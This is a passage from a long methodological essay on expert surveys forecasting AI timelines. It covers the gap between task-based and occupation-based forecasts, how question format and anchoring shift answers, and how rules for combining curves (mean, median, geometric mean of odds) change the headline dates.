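- what comes first, which could be nothing, four ordinary examples, or a request to name the hardest example;
- an extra note, which could be absent, say that physical work counts, or repeat that nobody has to be using the machines.

That makes 36 versions. With 2,700 respondents, about as many as in 2023, each version would get only 75 answers, but the organiser can pool answers across versions. Half the sample would see "task" and half "occupation", and chance would rarely move the difference between the halves by more than four points. Testing whether another feature changes that difference means comparing four groups of at least 450 people, where chance could account for about nine points. The experiment would therefore detect any cause responsible for half the gap but could miss a minor one.

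| If the gap comes from | Then it should shrink when |
|---|---|
| The assumption about science | Both groups get the assumption, or neither does |
| Confusion with adoption | Both groups read the reminder about adoption |
| Physical work | Both groups read that physical work counts |
| The earlier questions | Both groups start with the same kind of example |
| Responsibility | None of these changes, so it would persist throughout |

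Asking for the hardest example helps distinguish between two versions of the second-to-last explanation. If four ordinary examples lower the answers as much as the hardest one does, listing parts is enough to make the whole look harder. If only the hardest example lowers them, people are adjusting for a difficult case they had overlooked.

### One belief or two?

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are two ways of asking the same question. Their definitions are nearly identical, so careful respondents should in principle give the same date for both. He therefore merges the answers into one curve. In his view, the gap between the answers shows that many researchers have no settled belief about when machines will surpass people and form one when asked.

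The alternative is that researchers do have fairly stable views, but about two different things. Grace and colleagues leave this open, calling the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. The forecasts for AI researchers and their papers fit this view. So does a pattern that Adamczewski found in the fitted curves. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL curves bunch near 0% and near 100%, with few in between, while the HLMI curves never split so sharply. Perhaps some people read "occupation" as "task" and others read it as something much more demanding. (The split may also owe something to the fitting, since half the respondents gave no probabilities beyond 2073.)

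The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) has appeared in three consecutive surveys. This doesn't show whether respondents hold different beliefs about the two events or were misled by the questions, because a misleading question would mislead people each time. Researchers could learn more by asking the same few hundred people both questions, pointing out that HLMI seems to imply FAOL, and letting them revise their answers. Bringing the two dates together would suggest that a respondent had one belief and expressed it badly, while keeping them apart for a stated reason, such as that no machine will be trusted to run a hospital, would suggest two separate beliefs.

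Until somebody does this, the second view seems somewhat more likely to explain at least part of the gap, since the word "occupation" appears to affect forecasts even for a single job. But anyone quoting the survey should give both dates.

Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave either the HLMI or the FAOL date, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. This is a small sample, but if those six had each picked a date by tossing a coin, they would all have picked the same one only one time in 32.

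They may have had innocent reasons, since HLMI comes first in the paper, has more than twice as many answers and sounds more like what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI Impacts' announcement of the 2022 results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, also led with the HLMI figure, 37 years, although it acknowledged in brackets that leaving out FAOL made the figure biased. A reader of this literature will usually learn that researchers expect human-level AI around 2047, but not that a similar question gave a date in the next century.

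### Other places to draw the line

"All" is an unusually strict standard, because a single task or occupation that AI cannot yet do is enough to delay the event. Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided it in their 2018 conference survey, which received 164 complete responses, by asking about shares of paid tasks, with the work of a typical human as the standard. They did not use the term AGI or any similar term, and they explained that tasks differ from jobs, since AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer.

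| What AI can do | Median years to a 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of paid tasks, using any number of systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of paid tasks, using any number of systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of paid tasks, using one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of paid tasks, using any number of systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of paid tasks, using one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

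Raising the threshold from 50% of tasks to 90% adds 15 years to the forecast time until AI has an even chance of reaching it, and raising it to 99% adds another 25. Requiring a single system to do all the tasks adds 7.5 years at the 90% level and nothing at 99%. Fifteen respondents said AI would never reach the 99% threshold, compared with five for the 50% threshold.

The 50-year forecast for 99% of tasks, made in 2018, was for 2068. That is a little later than ESPAI's HLMI dates from 2016 and 2022 and about 70 years or more before its FAOL dates, so asking about *paid* work doesn't seem to be enough to push forecasts into the next century. It's odd, though, that doing 99% of tasks at a typical human's level got a later date than doing every task better and more cheaply. The surveys reached different people, but Gruetzemacher's respondents also worked up from 50% to 99%, which may have made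 them think harder about the last few tasks.

#### Possible, affordable or in use

Gruetzemacher and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that *replaces* people in at least half of economically useful work, but they asked respondents what AI would be able to do. The ten-year figure for half of all tasks is therefore a forecast of capability, and displacement could come much later. A reader who combines the paper's definition with its dates will wrongly think that the respondents predicted mass unemployment by 2028.

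A cost limit also affects when an AI system meets the definition. Suppose a worker charges $200 for a task and an AI system can do it just as well for $1,000. The system already meets a standard based on quality alone. It will become cheaper than the worker in a little over two years if its cost halves every year, or in about seven years if its cost falls by 20% a year. HLMI and FAOL both include a cost limit, so the limit can't explain the gap between them, but it makes both harder to compare with surveys that have none.

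*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI and work, starts from a US government list of 18,786 work tasks. It used GPT-4 to pick out those where a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and 62.6% qualified. An earlier study used a threshold of 50%, which fewer tasks can meet. Meeting either threshold does not mean that AI can do the task alone.

#### Some kinds of work only

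Organisers can also leave out physical work, as LEAP largely does in its definition of AGI, or ask about a single profession. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this to happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. This is compatible with a much later date for HLMI, because a machine that does excellent AI research might still be unable to wire a house. Many people think automated research would soon solve that too, but that is a further forecast. The milestone is hard to verify, since no company will ever face exactly that choice.

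#### One name, two definitions

Müller and Bostrom used the name HLMI before AI Impacts did, for the easier milestone in their poll, which was doing *most* human professions as well as a *typical* person. Sarma and colleagues use this older definition when they describe the 69-year gap, although the figure comes from the AI Impacts survey. The gap would be much less surprising under the older definition, because doing "most jobs, as well as a typical person" is easier than doing "all jobs, better and more cheaply". HLMI dates from different surveys can refer to different milestones, depending on which definition the respondents saw.

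### Turning a vague question into one that can resolve

If an organiser asks only "When will we have AGI?", two people who agree completely about the future of AI could give dates decades apart because they define AGI differently. In 2032 they could still disagree about whether it had arrived. The organiser needs to settle which tasks count, how many of them AI must do, how well, at what cost and who decides.

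One solution is a fixed test. The organiser takes the US government's task list and draws 500 tasks from it, choosing occupations in proportion to how many people work in them, and publishes the sample before anyone makes a forecast. The question then becomes:

> By 31 December 2032, will AI systems on general sale be able to do at least 450 of these 500 tasks?

The rules would go with it:

- Three experienced workers compare the AI's result with that of a worker of median skill, where possible without knowing which is which. The AI passes if at least two of them rate its result as good or better.
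- The AI gets the instructions that a new colleague would get, and no other help.
- The total cost, including equipment and failed attempts, must be no more than the worker's pay for the task.
- Physical tasks count, and the AI can use any robot on general sale.
- A named institute runs the test in the last three months of 2032. If it doesn't, the organiser cancels the question and scores nobody.

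To decide whether an event has happened, LEAP relies on the judgement of its own panelists, while Metaculus, an open forecasting platform, writes criteria for each question.

To see how much the details matter, suppose 300 of the 500 tasks are desk work and 200 are physical. In 2032 the AI matches the worker on 294 of the desk tasks and 150 of the physical ones, but it costs too much to use on 34 of those 444 tasks.

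| Version of the question | Result | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of desk tasks, at any cost | 294 of 300 (98%) | Yes |
| At least 90% of all tasks, at any cost | 444 of 500 (89%) | No |
| At least 90% of all tasks, within the cost limit | 410 of 500 (82%) | No |
| At least 80% of all tasks, within the cost limit | 410 of 500 (82%) | Yes |

The AI is the same in every row. The second row is also very close to the threshold. If AI could do exactly 90% of the full list, a random sample of 500 tasks would usually give a figure between 87% and 93%, so the choice of sample could determine whether the threshold is met. A larger sample would help, as would asking about several thresholds.

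The test covers only capability and cost, so an organiser who cares about displacement needs another question, perhaps whether total paid hours in today's occupations will have halved by a given date. That question would need a rule for recessions, which also reduce hours.

With a definition this precise, a "yes" means only that AI passed this test, which many people wouldn't call AGI. Respondents may also skim the rules and answer the vague question instead. The organiser can check for this in test interviews by describing the invented results above and asking each person whether the event has happened. If people who have read the same rules disagree, the wording needs more work.

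## Asking for a date: fixed years, fixed probabilities and anchoring

Surveys commonly ask when an event will happen in one of two ways. A fixed-years question names a year and asks for the probability that the event happens by then. A fixed-probabilities question names a probability and asks for the year by which the event becomes that likely. ESPAI gives each format to a random half of its respondents, and in 2023 the two halves' HLMI dates differed by 17 years.

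### Two questions about the same curve

Both formats ask for points on a person's cumulative distribution. Someone whose distribution reaches 50% at 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the formats logically equivalent for this reason, but reports that respondents didn't treat them as equivalent in any of its forecasting questions.

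The equivalence also holds for groups. Anyone who gives an event at least a 50% chance within 20 years must put the 50% date 20 years away or sooner. If software splits a sample at random, the share of people who think this should be about the same in both halves. An organiser can check this with the answers as people typed them, before fitting any curves. The median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski lists, fail the check:

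| Event | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance by each date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For HLMI, the fixed-years answers put both the 10% date and the 50% date twice as far away as the fixed-probabilities answers do. The fitted curves differ by the same ratio. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) with fixed probabilities and after 34 years (2057) with fixed years. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two formats equal weight.

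The FAOL answers look even more contradictory because they are for different points on the curve: the fixed-probabilities median was 70 years for a 50% chance, while the fixed-years median was a 10% chance within 50 years. A straight line between the fixed-probabilities medians gives about 23% at 50 years, about 13 percentage points above the fixed-years answer. The 10% date is 40 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 50 years away in the fixed-years format. The 50% dates cannot be compared directly, because the fixed-years question stopped at 50 years, when the median answer was still only 10%.

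The effect also appears when the question is about a single, familiar job. Only about half of the fixed-years group gave at least a 50% chance that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier. Confusion about "every task" or "all occupations" therefore can't fully explain the effect.

### The 2019 survey

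In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in a survey run mainly in September and October 2019. They wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. About 20% replied, and 289 gave usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. The definition was easier to meet than ESPAI's, since machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060.

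Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-probabilities format made forecast waits 57% shorter, but their figures imply 43%. They modelled the logarithm of the waiting time and found a coefficient of −0.570 for the format. Since *e*^−0.57 is about 0.57, the waits were 57% as long, or 43% shorter, with a margin of error from about 17% to 61% shorter. The same conversion gives waits 29% shorter for the 2016 survey. In the 2023 figures, 17 years is 50% shorter than 34.

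Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing these results to mention that none of them remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested. This is a serious problem for a surprising finding, but less so for the effect of question format, because the 2016 survey had already found an effect in the same direction and the much larger 2023 survey found it again.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts across the two surveys. These people got the same definition and format as before. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could easily be chance in such a small group. When the researchers tested the formats separately, the fixed-years answers had changed more than chance would usually produce (*p* = 0.03), while the fixed-probabilities answers showed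 no sign of a change (*p* = 0.86). This is weak evidence because so few people answered in each format, but the choice of format could have determined whether a survey organiser concluded that experts had changed their minds.

### Why the format might matter

#### Assuming that the event will happen

Someone who gives HLMI a 70% chance of ever arriving cannot name a year by which it is 90% likely to have arrived. Respondents to the 2023 survey could write "never" instead, but at most about one in 200 can have done so, because the organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years and the average answer for the 90% date was 457,000 years. Others who doubted that HLMI would ever arrive may have answered as if it were certain to.

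Suppose they did, and that they actually believed HLMI had a 60% chance of ever arriving. Their medians of 5, 20 and 50 years would then be estimates of when HLMI will arrive if it ever does. Drawing straight lines between those points and multiplying by 0.6 gives chances of 14% in 10 years, 30% in 20 and 46% in 40. These are surprisingly close to the fixed-years medians of 10%, 30% and 50%, given that the 60% is an invented figure.

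The same explanation doesn't work well for retail salespeople. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance that machines could do that job by 2073, which leaves at most 10% for "never". A respondent who ignored that 10% would raise a 45% chance by 2043 to 50%. That would add a few people to the half who already gave at least 50%, but the share would still be far below 85%. So this mechanism may account for much of the gap for HLMI, but there must also be another cause.

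#### Taking a hint from the years on offer

Respondents who have no firm view may assume that the organiser picked sensible years. They might then give a low probability for the earliest year and a high one for the latest, whatever those years are. Asking about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead would then produce later and more spread-out forecasts than asking about 1, 5 and 10.

People clearly don't do only this. The HLMI and FAOL groups were asked about almost the same years (HLMI's last year was 40 instead of 50, originally by mistake) and gave very different probabilities. But the years may still influence the answers. Zhang and colleagues also asked about specific milestones, and their fixed-years questions used 1, 5 and 10 years, whereas the 2016 survey had used 10, 20 and 50. The combined date moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered, including by about 25 years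 for writing a bestselling novel and 29 years for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition.

Progress in language models could explain this, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But people who answered both surveys in the fixed-probabilities format, which hadn't changed, gave later dates for the milestones in 2019 (*p* = 0.041). If researchers had become more optimistic, those dates should have moved earlier too. The comparison is imperfect, because only 41 people gave milestone forecasts in both surveys, and the 2019 survey asked when somebody would achieve each milestone and make it public, which is harder than making it feasible. An organiser could settle the matter by giving random groups different sets of years, with one year in common.

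#### Rounding down to zero

Respondents can easily enter 0% when their true answer is 2%. At least half of the fixed-years group gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years, and at least 15% gave it a 0% chance within 50. If someone enters 0% for all three periods, the organiser learns nothing about when they think the event might happen after the last one.

Rounding can't explain much of the gap between formats, though. If half the FAOL group had meant 2% and typed 0%, the average chance within 10 years would have been 7% instead of 6%. Rounding also doesn't explain why the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30% instead of 50%. Rounding matters more to somebody planning for an early arrival, for whom 2% and 0% are very different answers.

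#### Misreading "within"

Some people may read "within 20 years" as "between 10 and 20 years from now". Suppose a respondent expects a 20% chance in the first ten years, another 30% in the next ten and the remaining 50% in the thirty years after that. If she enters 20%, 30% and 50%, the organiser sees a valid curve that reaches 50% after 50 years, although she meant 20 years.

Seven people in the 2023 survey gave probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, which suggests they made this mistake. But Grace and colleagues looked for such totals only among the 196 people who had given falling probabilities somewhere, so they would have missed our invented respondent. Showing people their curve as they type would let them notice the mistake themselves.

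### Which format is more accurate?

Nobody knows whether asking about fixed years or fixed probabilities gives more accurate predictions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites psychological research by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore and by Wallsten, Shlomi and colleagues, which had documented differences between the two formats outside AI. The paper found no clear guidance in that research on which format is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues still listed this as a question for future research in 2022, and Grace and colleagues said in 2024 that they didn't know either.

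ESPAI averages the formats, which at least limits the error. If 17 years is right for HLMI, the combined forecast of 24 years is 7 years too late, and if 34 is right, it is 10 years too early. Choosing the wrong format would have meant an error of 17 years. Adamczewski also favours combining the formats, as he does with the HLMI and FAOL answers, because he thinks a survey has to combine such answers to be useful.

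The format also matters when comparing surveys. According to the 2016 paper, other recent polls about HLMI had used fixed probabilities, so they probably gave earlier dates than they would have with fixed years. But the format can't explain the change in ESPAI's forecasts between 2022 and 2023. Even the half of the 2023 sample asked with fixed years put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

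Organisers can compare the accuracy of the formats using milestones that resolve quickly. For each format, about half of the milestones whose forecast 50% date has passed should have been reached. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check with the formats combined. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and two were. The 2019 forecasts implied between one and two, and one was. Both results are within the range of chance, but they don't show which format did better.

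Separate scores for each format would need careful interpretation, because fixed-probabilities questions produce earlier dates and so will look more accurate in any period when AI advances faster than people expected. The test should therefore include milestones from areas where progress is slow, such as robotics, as well as areas where it is fast.

### Other anchors

The order of the questions can supply an anchor. If a fixed-probabilities question starts with the 10% date, a respondent who enters "5 years" may work upwards from there, while one who starts with the 90% date may work downwards from 50 or 100. Respondents could also have anchored on the dates they gave for specific occupations just before the FAOL question. In 2016 those answers were 10 to 13 years for truck drivers and 80 to 124 years for AI researchers, depending on where the respondents had studied, so anchoring could have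 made the FAOL date either earlier or later.

Showing example odds beside the answer box, as in Karger's experiment with college graduates, is another risk. The examples seem to matter most when the true answer might be tiny. A person who sees that some events have odds of one in a million may change a 1% chance of extinction to 0.001%, a thousandfold difference. The same change to the chance of HLMI within ten years would lower it by about one percentage point and hardly affect the median year. Grace and colleagues doubt that examples would radically lower their respondents' estimates of extinction risk, because those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers. But people who already worry about AI may also think about it more, so only an experiment with AI researchers would show how easily examples can sway them.

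Respondents may also know dates from earlier surveys or famous forecasters. In 2023, 44% of the 671 people asked said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and only 10% said "a lot", so many evidently had some typical date in mind. But the answers didn't cluster around one date, as they should have if a well-known date had strongly influenced them. In the fixed-probabilities format, the middle 70% of answers for HLMI's 50% date ranged from 7 to 50 years away. An organiser could measure the influence of a published forecast by showing it to only a random half of the sample.

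### Is AGI always 15 to 25 years away?

The usual source for the claim that experts always put AGI about 20 years away is Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. If the claim is true, experts' forecasts would depend more on the year in which they were asked than on AI. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, of which 95 were about when it would arrive. They gave each of these 95 a single date and found that the most common range was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

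"Most common" is a long way from "always". Armstrong later counted the predictions again by type of forecaster, using a slightly wider range, and Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, published the results:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
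| All | 36% | 22% |

Nearly two thirds of the predictions fall outside the range of 10 to 25 years away. AI researchers were almost as likely to name a date more than 75 years away as one in that range. The predictions still show some clustering, because only about 16% of the total would fall in the range if those within 75 years were spread evenly. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but thought that every group except "others" favoured that range.

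The original paper also mistakenly claimed that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one option. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appear in both groups because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes didn't. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. The error doesn't affect the count of predictions by distance, but the comparison no longer supports the claim that experts and non-experts follow the same pattern.

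The collection is also weak evidence of what people predict regardless of when they are asked. An edited version, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, has only six predictions from before 1980, and these probably forecast AI systematically sooner than the later predictions did. AI Impacts also found that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. This makes sense, because someone who expects AI in 20 years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 200.

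In surveys since then, the number of years to the forecast date has not stayed constant. ESPAI's HLMI date was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues repeat the claim about 15 to 25 years, with a warning about the limited data. They also report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 (50 years away) to about 2033 in early 2026 (7 years away).

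Even if forecasters always predicted AGI the same number of years ahead, that wouldn't prove they were unreasonable. Suppose AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year and nothing signals its arrival in advance. The median date is then always about 23 years away, until AGI arrives. Somebody who believed this in 1952 would have given a 16% chance that AGI still wouldn't have arrived by 2012. Seeing that happen should have made them doubt the 3% but not abandon it. It would be unreasonable, though, to keep predicting the same number of years ahead after seeing a lot of progress.

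The format may also have contributed to the pattern. A person who publishes a prediction usually names a year, which is closer to answering a fixed-probabilities question. In 2023, the median answer to that question for HLMI was 20 years, in the middle of Armstrong and Sotala's range. Respondents given fixed years instead reached 50% only at 40 years, so the same survey could have supported or contradicted the claim, depending on the format.

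### A procedure for asking

An organiser can measure the effect of the format and then ask respondents to deal with it:

1. Ask for the chance that the event ever happens. The fixed-probabilities question can then ask when it will happen *if* it does, as LEAP's question about AGI did.
2. Give a random half of the sample fixed years and the other half fixed probabilities. Within each half, vary the years on offer and the order of the questions.
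3. On a later page, ask each person in the other format.
4. Show people where their answers conflict, and let them change any of them.
5. Publish the first answers for each format, the combined forecast and the revised answers.

Suppose a respondent gives the event an 80% chance of ever happening and, if it does, a 50% chance of happening within 20 years. Together these imply a 40% chance within 20 years, but on the later page she puts that chance at 25%. The software shows her both figures in random order and asks which is closer to what she thinks. She might raise the 25%, move her 50% date beyond 20 years, or lower the 80%. She should also be able to say that she can't choose, because forcing a choice would hide that she has no settled view.

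The revised answers show how much the first format still matters. Here are two invented outcomes for the average chance within 20 years:

| Format that people saw first | First answer | Revised answer, outcome A | Revised answer, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 30% | 38% | 31% |
| Fixed probabilities | 48% | 40% | 47% |

In outcome A the groups nearly agree, and the organiser can reasonably publish a single forecast of about 39%. In outcome B people have adjusted their second answer to fit their first, so the first format still anchors them, and the organiser should publish a range of 31% to 47%. Agreement would mean that the result no longer depended much on which question came first, but the forecast could still be inaccurate.

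With 300 people in each group, the averages would rarely differ by more than about five percentage points by chance. A survey as large as ESPAI could therefore give the extra pages to 600 people and keep the questionnaire short for everyone else.

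## Combining many answers into one forecast

ESPAI's organisers turn the separate answers to their survey into a single date, such as 2047, by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the combined forecast depends heavily on the rule for combining the curves and hardly at all on the choice of curve.

### From three answers to a curve

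ESPAI needs curves to merge its fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. Curves also make the editions comparable, since "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each one. An organiser interested only in 2043 can ask about that year and average the answers without fitting curves.

Grace and colleagues use a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape sets how lopsided it is. The median answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. For a respondent who gives those answers, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years is a close fit, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the same dates.

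Other sets of answers don't fit any gamma curve exactly. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20, and 90% within 150. The first two answers fix the curve's shape and scale, and the only gamma curve that matches them reaches 90% after about 35 years. The fitted curve must therefore miss at least one of the three answers, and a loss function, which scores how badly a curve misses, determines which.

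Grace and colleagues used squared error, which adds up (*p* − *q*)² over the three points, where *p* is the respondent's probability and *q* is the curve's. Log loss instead adds up −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]. If a respondent says 50%, moving the curve from 50% to 55% adds 0.0025 to the squared error. If she says 94%, moving it from 94% to 99% adds the same amount of squared error, but about twelve times as much log loss as the first move. The larger penalty seems right, because someone who says 94% gives six times as much probability to the event not happening by that date as someone who says 99%.

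For the respondent with the 150-year answer, the best gamma curves are roughly these:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Lowest squared error | 10% | 50% | Over 99.99% |
| Lowest log loss | 21% | 35% | 92% |

The curve fitted by minimizing squared error matches two of the expert's answers exactly but drops the 10% chance she gave to a very long wait. The curve fitted with log loss keeps most of that chance but fits the other two answers less closely.

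This happens with real answers too. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve had 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. He estimates that fitting by squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. In the worst cases, the curve missed the 10% or 90% point but never the 50% point.

He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. Their mathematics is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public. He also tried log loss and several other standard distributions. None of these changes moved the combined forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. An organiser should still prefer curves that match the answers, because a bad fit misrepresents a person's forecast even when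 it barely changes the combined one.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

With the curves in hand, the organiser can pick a year and average everyone's probabilities, or pick a probability and average everyone's years. These sound interchangeable, but they give different forecasts. Here are two invented respondents, with smooth curves through their answers:

| Chance of the event | Carla | Dev | Average of their years | Year in which their average probability reaches this level |
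|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 30 years | 17.5 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 60 years | 35 years | 24 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 120 years | 70 years | 95 years |

Averaging probabilities gives a much wider forecast, because it counts the disagreement between Carla and Dev as uncertainty about the date. Carla gives about a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within 6 years and Dev gives almost none, so the average is already about 10%. Averaging years gives a forecast centered between theirs and about as narrow as each. The wider forecast better reflects the uncertainty of a planner who can't tell which of them is right.

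Averaging years also breaks down when somebody gives an enormous number. If Eve joins the group and says it will take a million years to reach a 50% chance, the average of the three 50% dates rises to more than 333,000 years. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is still 843 years. The average probability is much less affected, because Eve can't give a probability below 0%. It now reaches 50% after 60 years, and in a group of hundreds her answer would hardly change it.

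A few extreme answers can dominate the mean date in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In the fixed-probabilities format, the typical respondent put the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) 70 years away, but the mean was 784,000 years. About 390 people answered in that format, and "never" counts as 100 million years, so three such answers would be enough to produce that mean. Grace and colleagues average probabilities instead of dates, and report that the number they chose to stand for "never" made no difference to their results.

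The median avoids this problem because it gives the same answer whether it is taken over people's probabilities for a given year or their dates for a given probability. Adamczewski believes this is probably a theorem but hasn't written a proof. The reasoning is short, at least for an odd number of people whose curves rise steadily. Someone gives the event at least a 50% chance by 2060 exactly when their 50% date is 2060 or earlier, so if more than half the group meets one condition, more than half meets the other. With an even number of people, the two medians can differ slightly, because each is usually the midpoint between the two middle answers.

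The median has a serious drawback for anyone worried about an early arrival, because it doesn't reflect how high a minority's estimates are. If 30% of experts give an event a 50% chance by 2030 and the other 70% give it 1%, the mean is about 16% and the median is 1%. The median would still be 1% if the minority were certain the event would happen by then.

### Averaging the odds

The mean and the median both change little when an extreme answer becomes more extreme. Suppose two people give an event a 1% and a 10% chance, for a mean of 5.5%. If the more doubtful person says 0.1% instead, her answer is ten times smaller, but the mean only falls to 5.05%.

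The geometric mean of odds does reflect that change. Calculating it for two people means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the square root, and converting the result back to a probability.

| Answers | Odds | Geometric mean of the odds | As a probability | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 1/99 and 1/9 | 0.0335 | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 1/999 and 1/9 | 0.0105 | 1.0% | 5.05% |

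Whether the geometric mean improves on the ordinary average depends on what a forecaster meant by 0.1%. If they thought about it and believe the odds are a thousand to one against, their answer contains important information that is mostly lost in the ordinary average. But many people type a tiny number to mean "unlikely", and the geometric mean then gives a careless answer a lot of influence.

The method also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. Multiplying by zero makes the group's forecast 0% if one person answers 0%. An answer of 100% makes it 100%, and if the group contains both, the result is undefined. The plain method therefore can't be used for ESPAI, because many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer rounds to them.

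An organiser can get round this by replacing the extreme answers with less extreme ones, which statisticians call winsorizing. Unfortunately, the replacement value then largely determines the result. Imagine that nine people give a 20% chance and one gives 0%:

| The 0% becomes | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.0001% | 7% |
| Left at 0% | 0% |

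The ordinary average is 18%. For this reason, Adamczewski did not use winsorized odds for his headline result, but he did use them to show how much the ordinary average discounts strong opinions. For both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary average gives roughly the same forecast as the geometric mean of odds with every answer below about 10% raised to 10% and every answer above about 90% lowered to 90%. He considers limiting answers this way quite extreme, since the survey asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

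### The 2023 forecast under different rules

Adamczewski's preferred analysis gives different numbers from the published one because it pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, uses the flexible curves, and takes the median instead of the mean.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
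| Occupations (FAOL), gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His pooled forecast reaches 80% earlier than both of the forecasts it combines, although a mixture should fall between them. The switch from mean to median causes this. For every milestone he compared, Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean, overtakes it later, and produces a more confident forecast overall. A few enthusiasts pull the mean up in the early years and a few sceptics hold it down in the later years, but neither group has much effect on the median.

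The table's figures are enough to estimate the pooled forecast using the mean instead of the median. In 2110 the mean chance is 80% for tasks (HLMI) and 50% for occupations (FAOL), so with equal weight the pooled mean is 65%. It would therefore reach 80% well after 2110 instead of in 2103. At the early end, Grace and colleagues give FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, and a straight line between the task dates gives HLMI about 31% by then, so the pooled mean reaches 20% around 2037 instead of 2048. The 50% date would still be in the 2070s.

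So pooling accounts for most of the change in the middle date, and using the median accounts for much of the change at the ends. Adamczewski describes his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it because it conveniently gives the same answer for years and probabilities, and he calls the mean a reasonable option. Anyone who plans around "20% by 2048" is therefore relying on the part of the analysis that Adamczewski trusts least, and another reasonable choice would make that date about eleven years earlier.

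The year 2843 shouldn't be taken literally under any rule, because for half the respondents, everything after 2073 comes from the fitted curve. The mean climbs slowly because, for a sizeable minority of respondents, the probability of FAOL is still close to 0% centuries from now. Readers can reasonably conclude from the date only that the average never gets near certainty on any timescale that matters.

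#### 2110 or 2116?

Adamczewski's table gives 2110 as the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL), but the published date, which he also quotes, is 2116. Both dates come from fitting gamma curves by squared error and combining them with the mean, so they should agree, as they do for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). He doesn't explain the difference.

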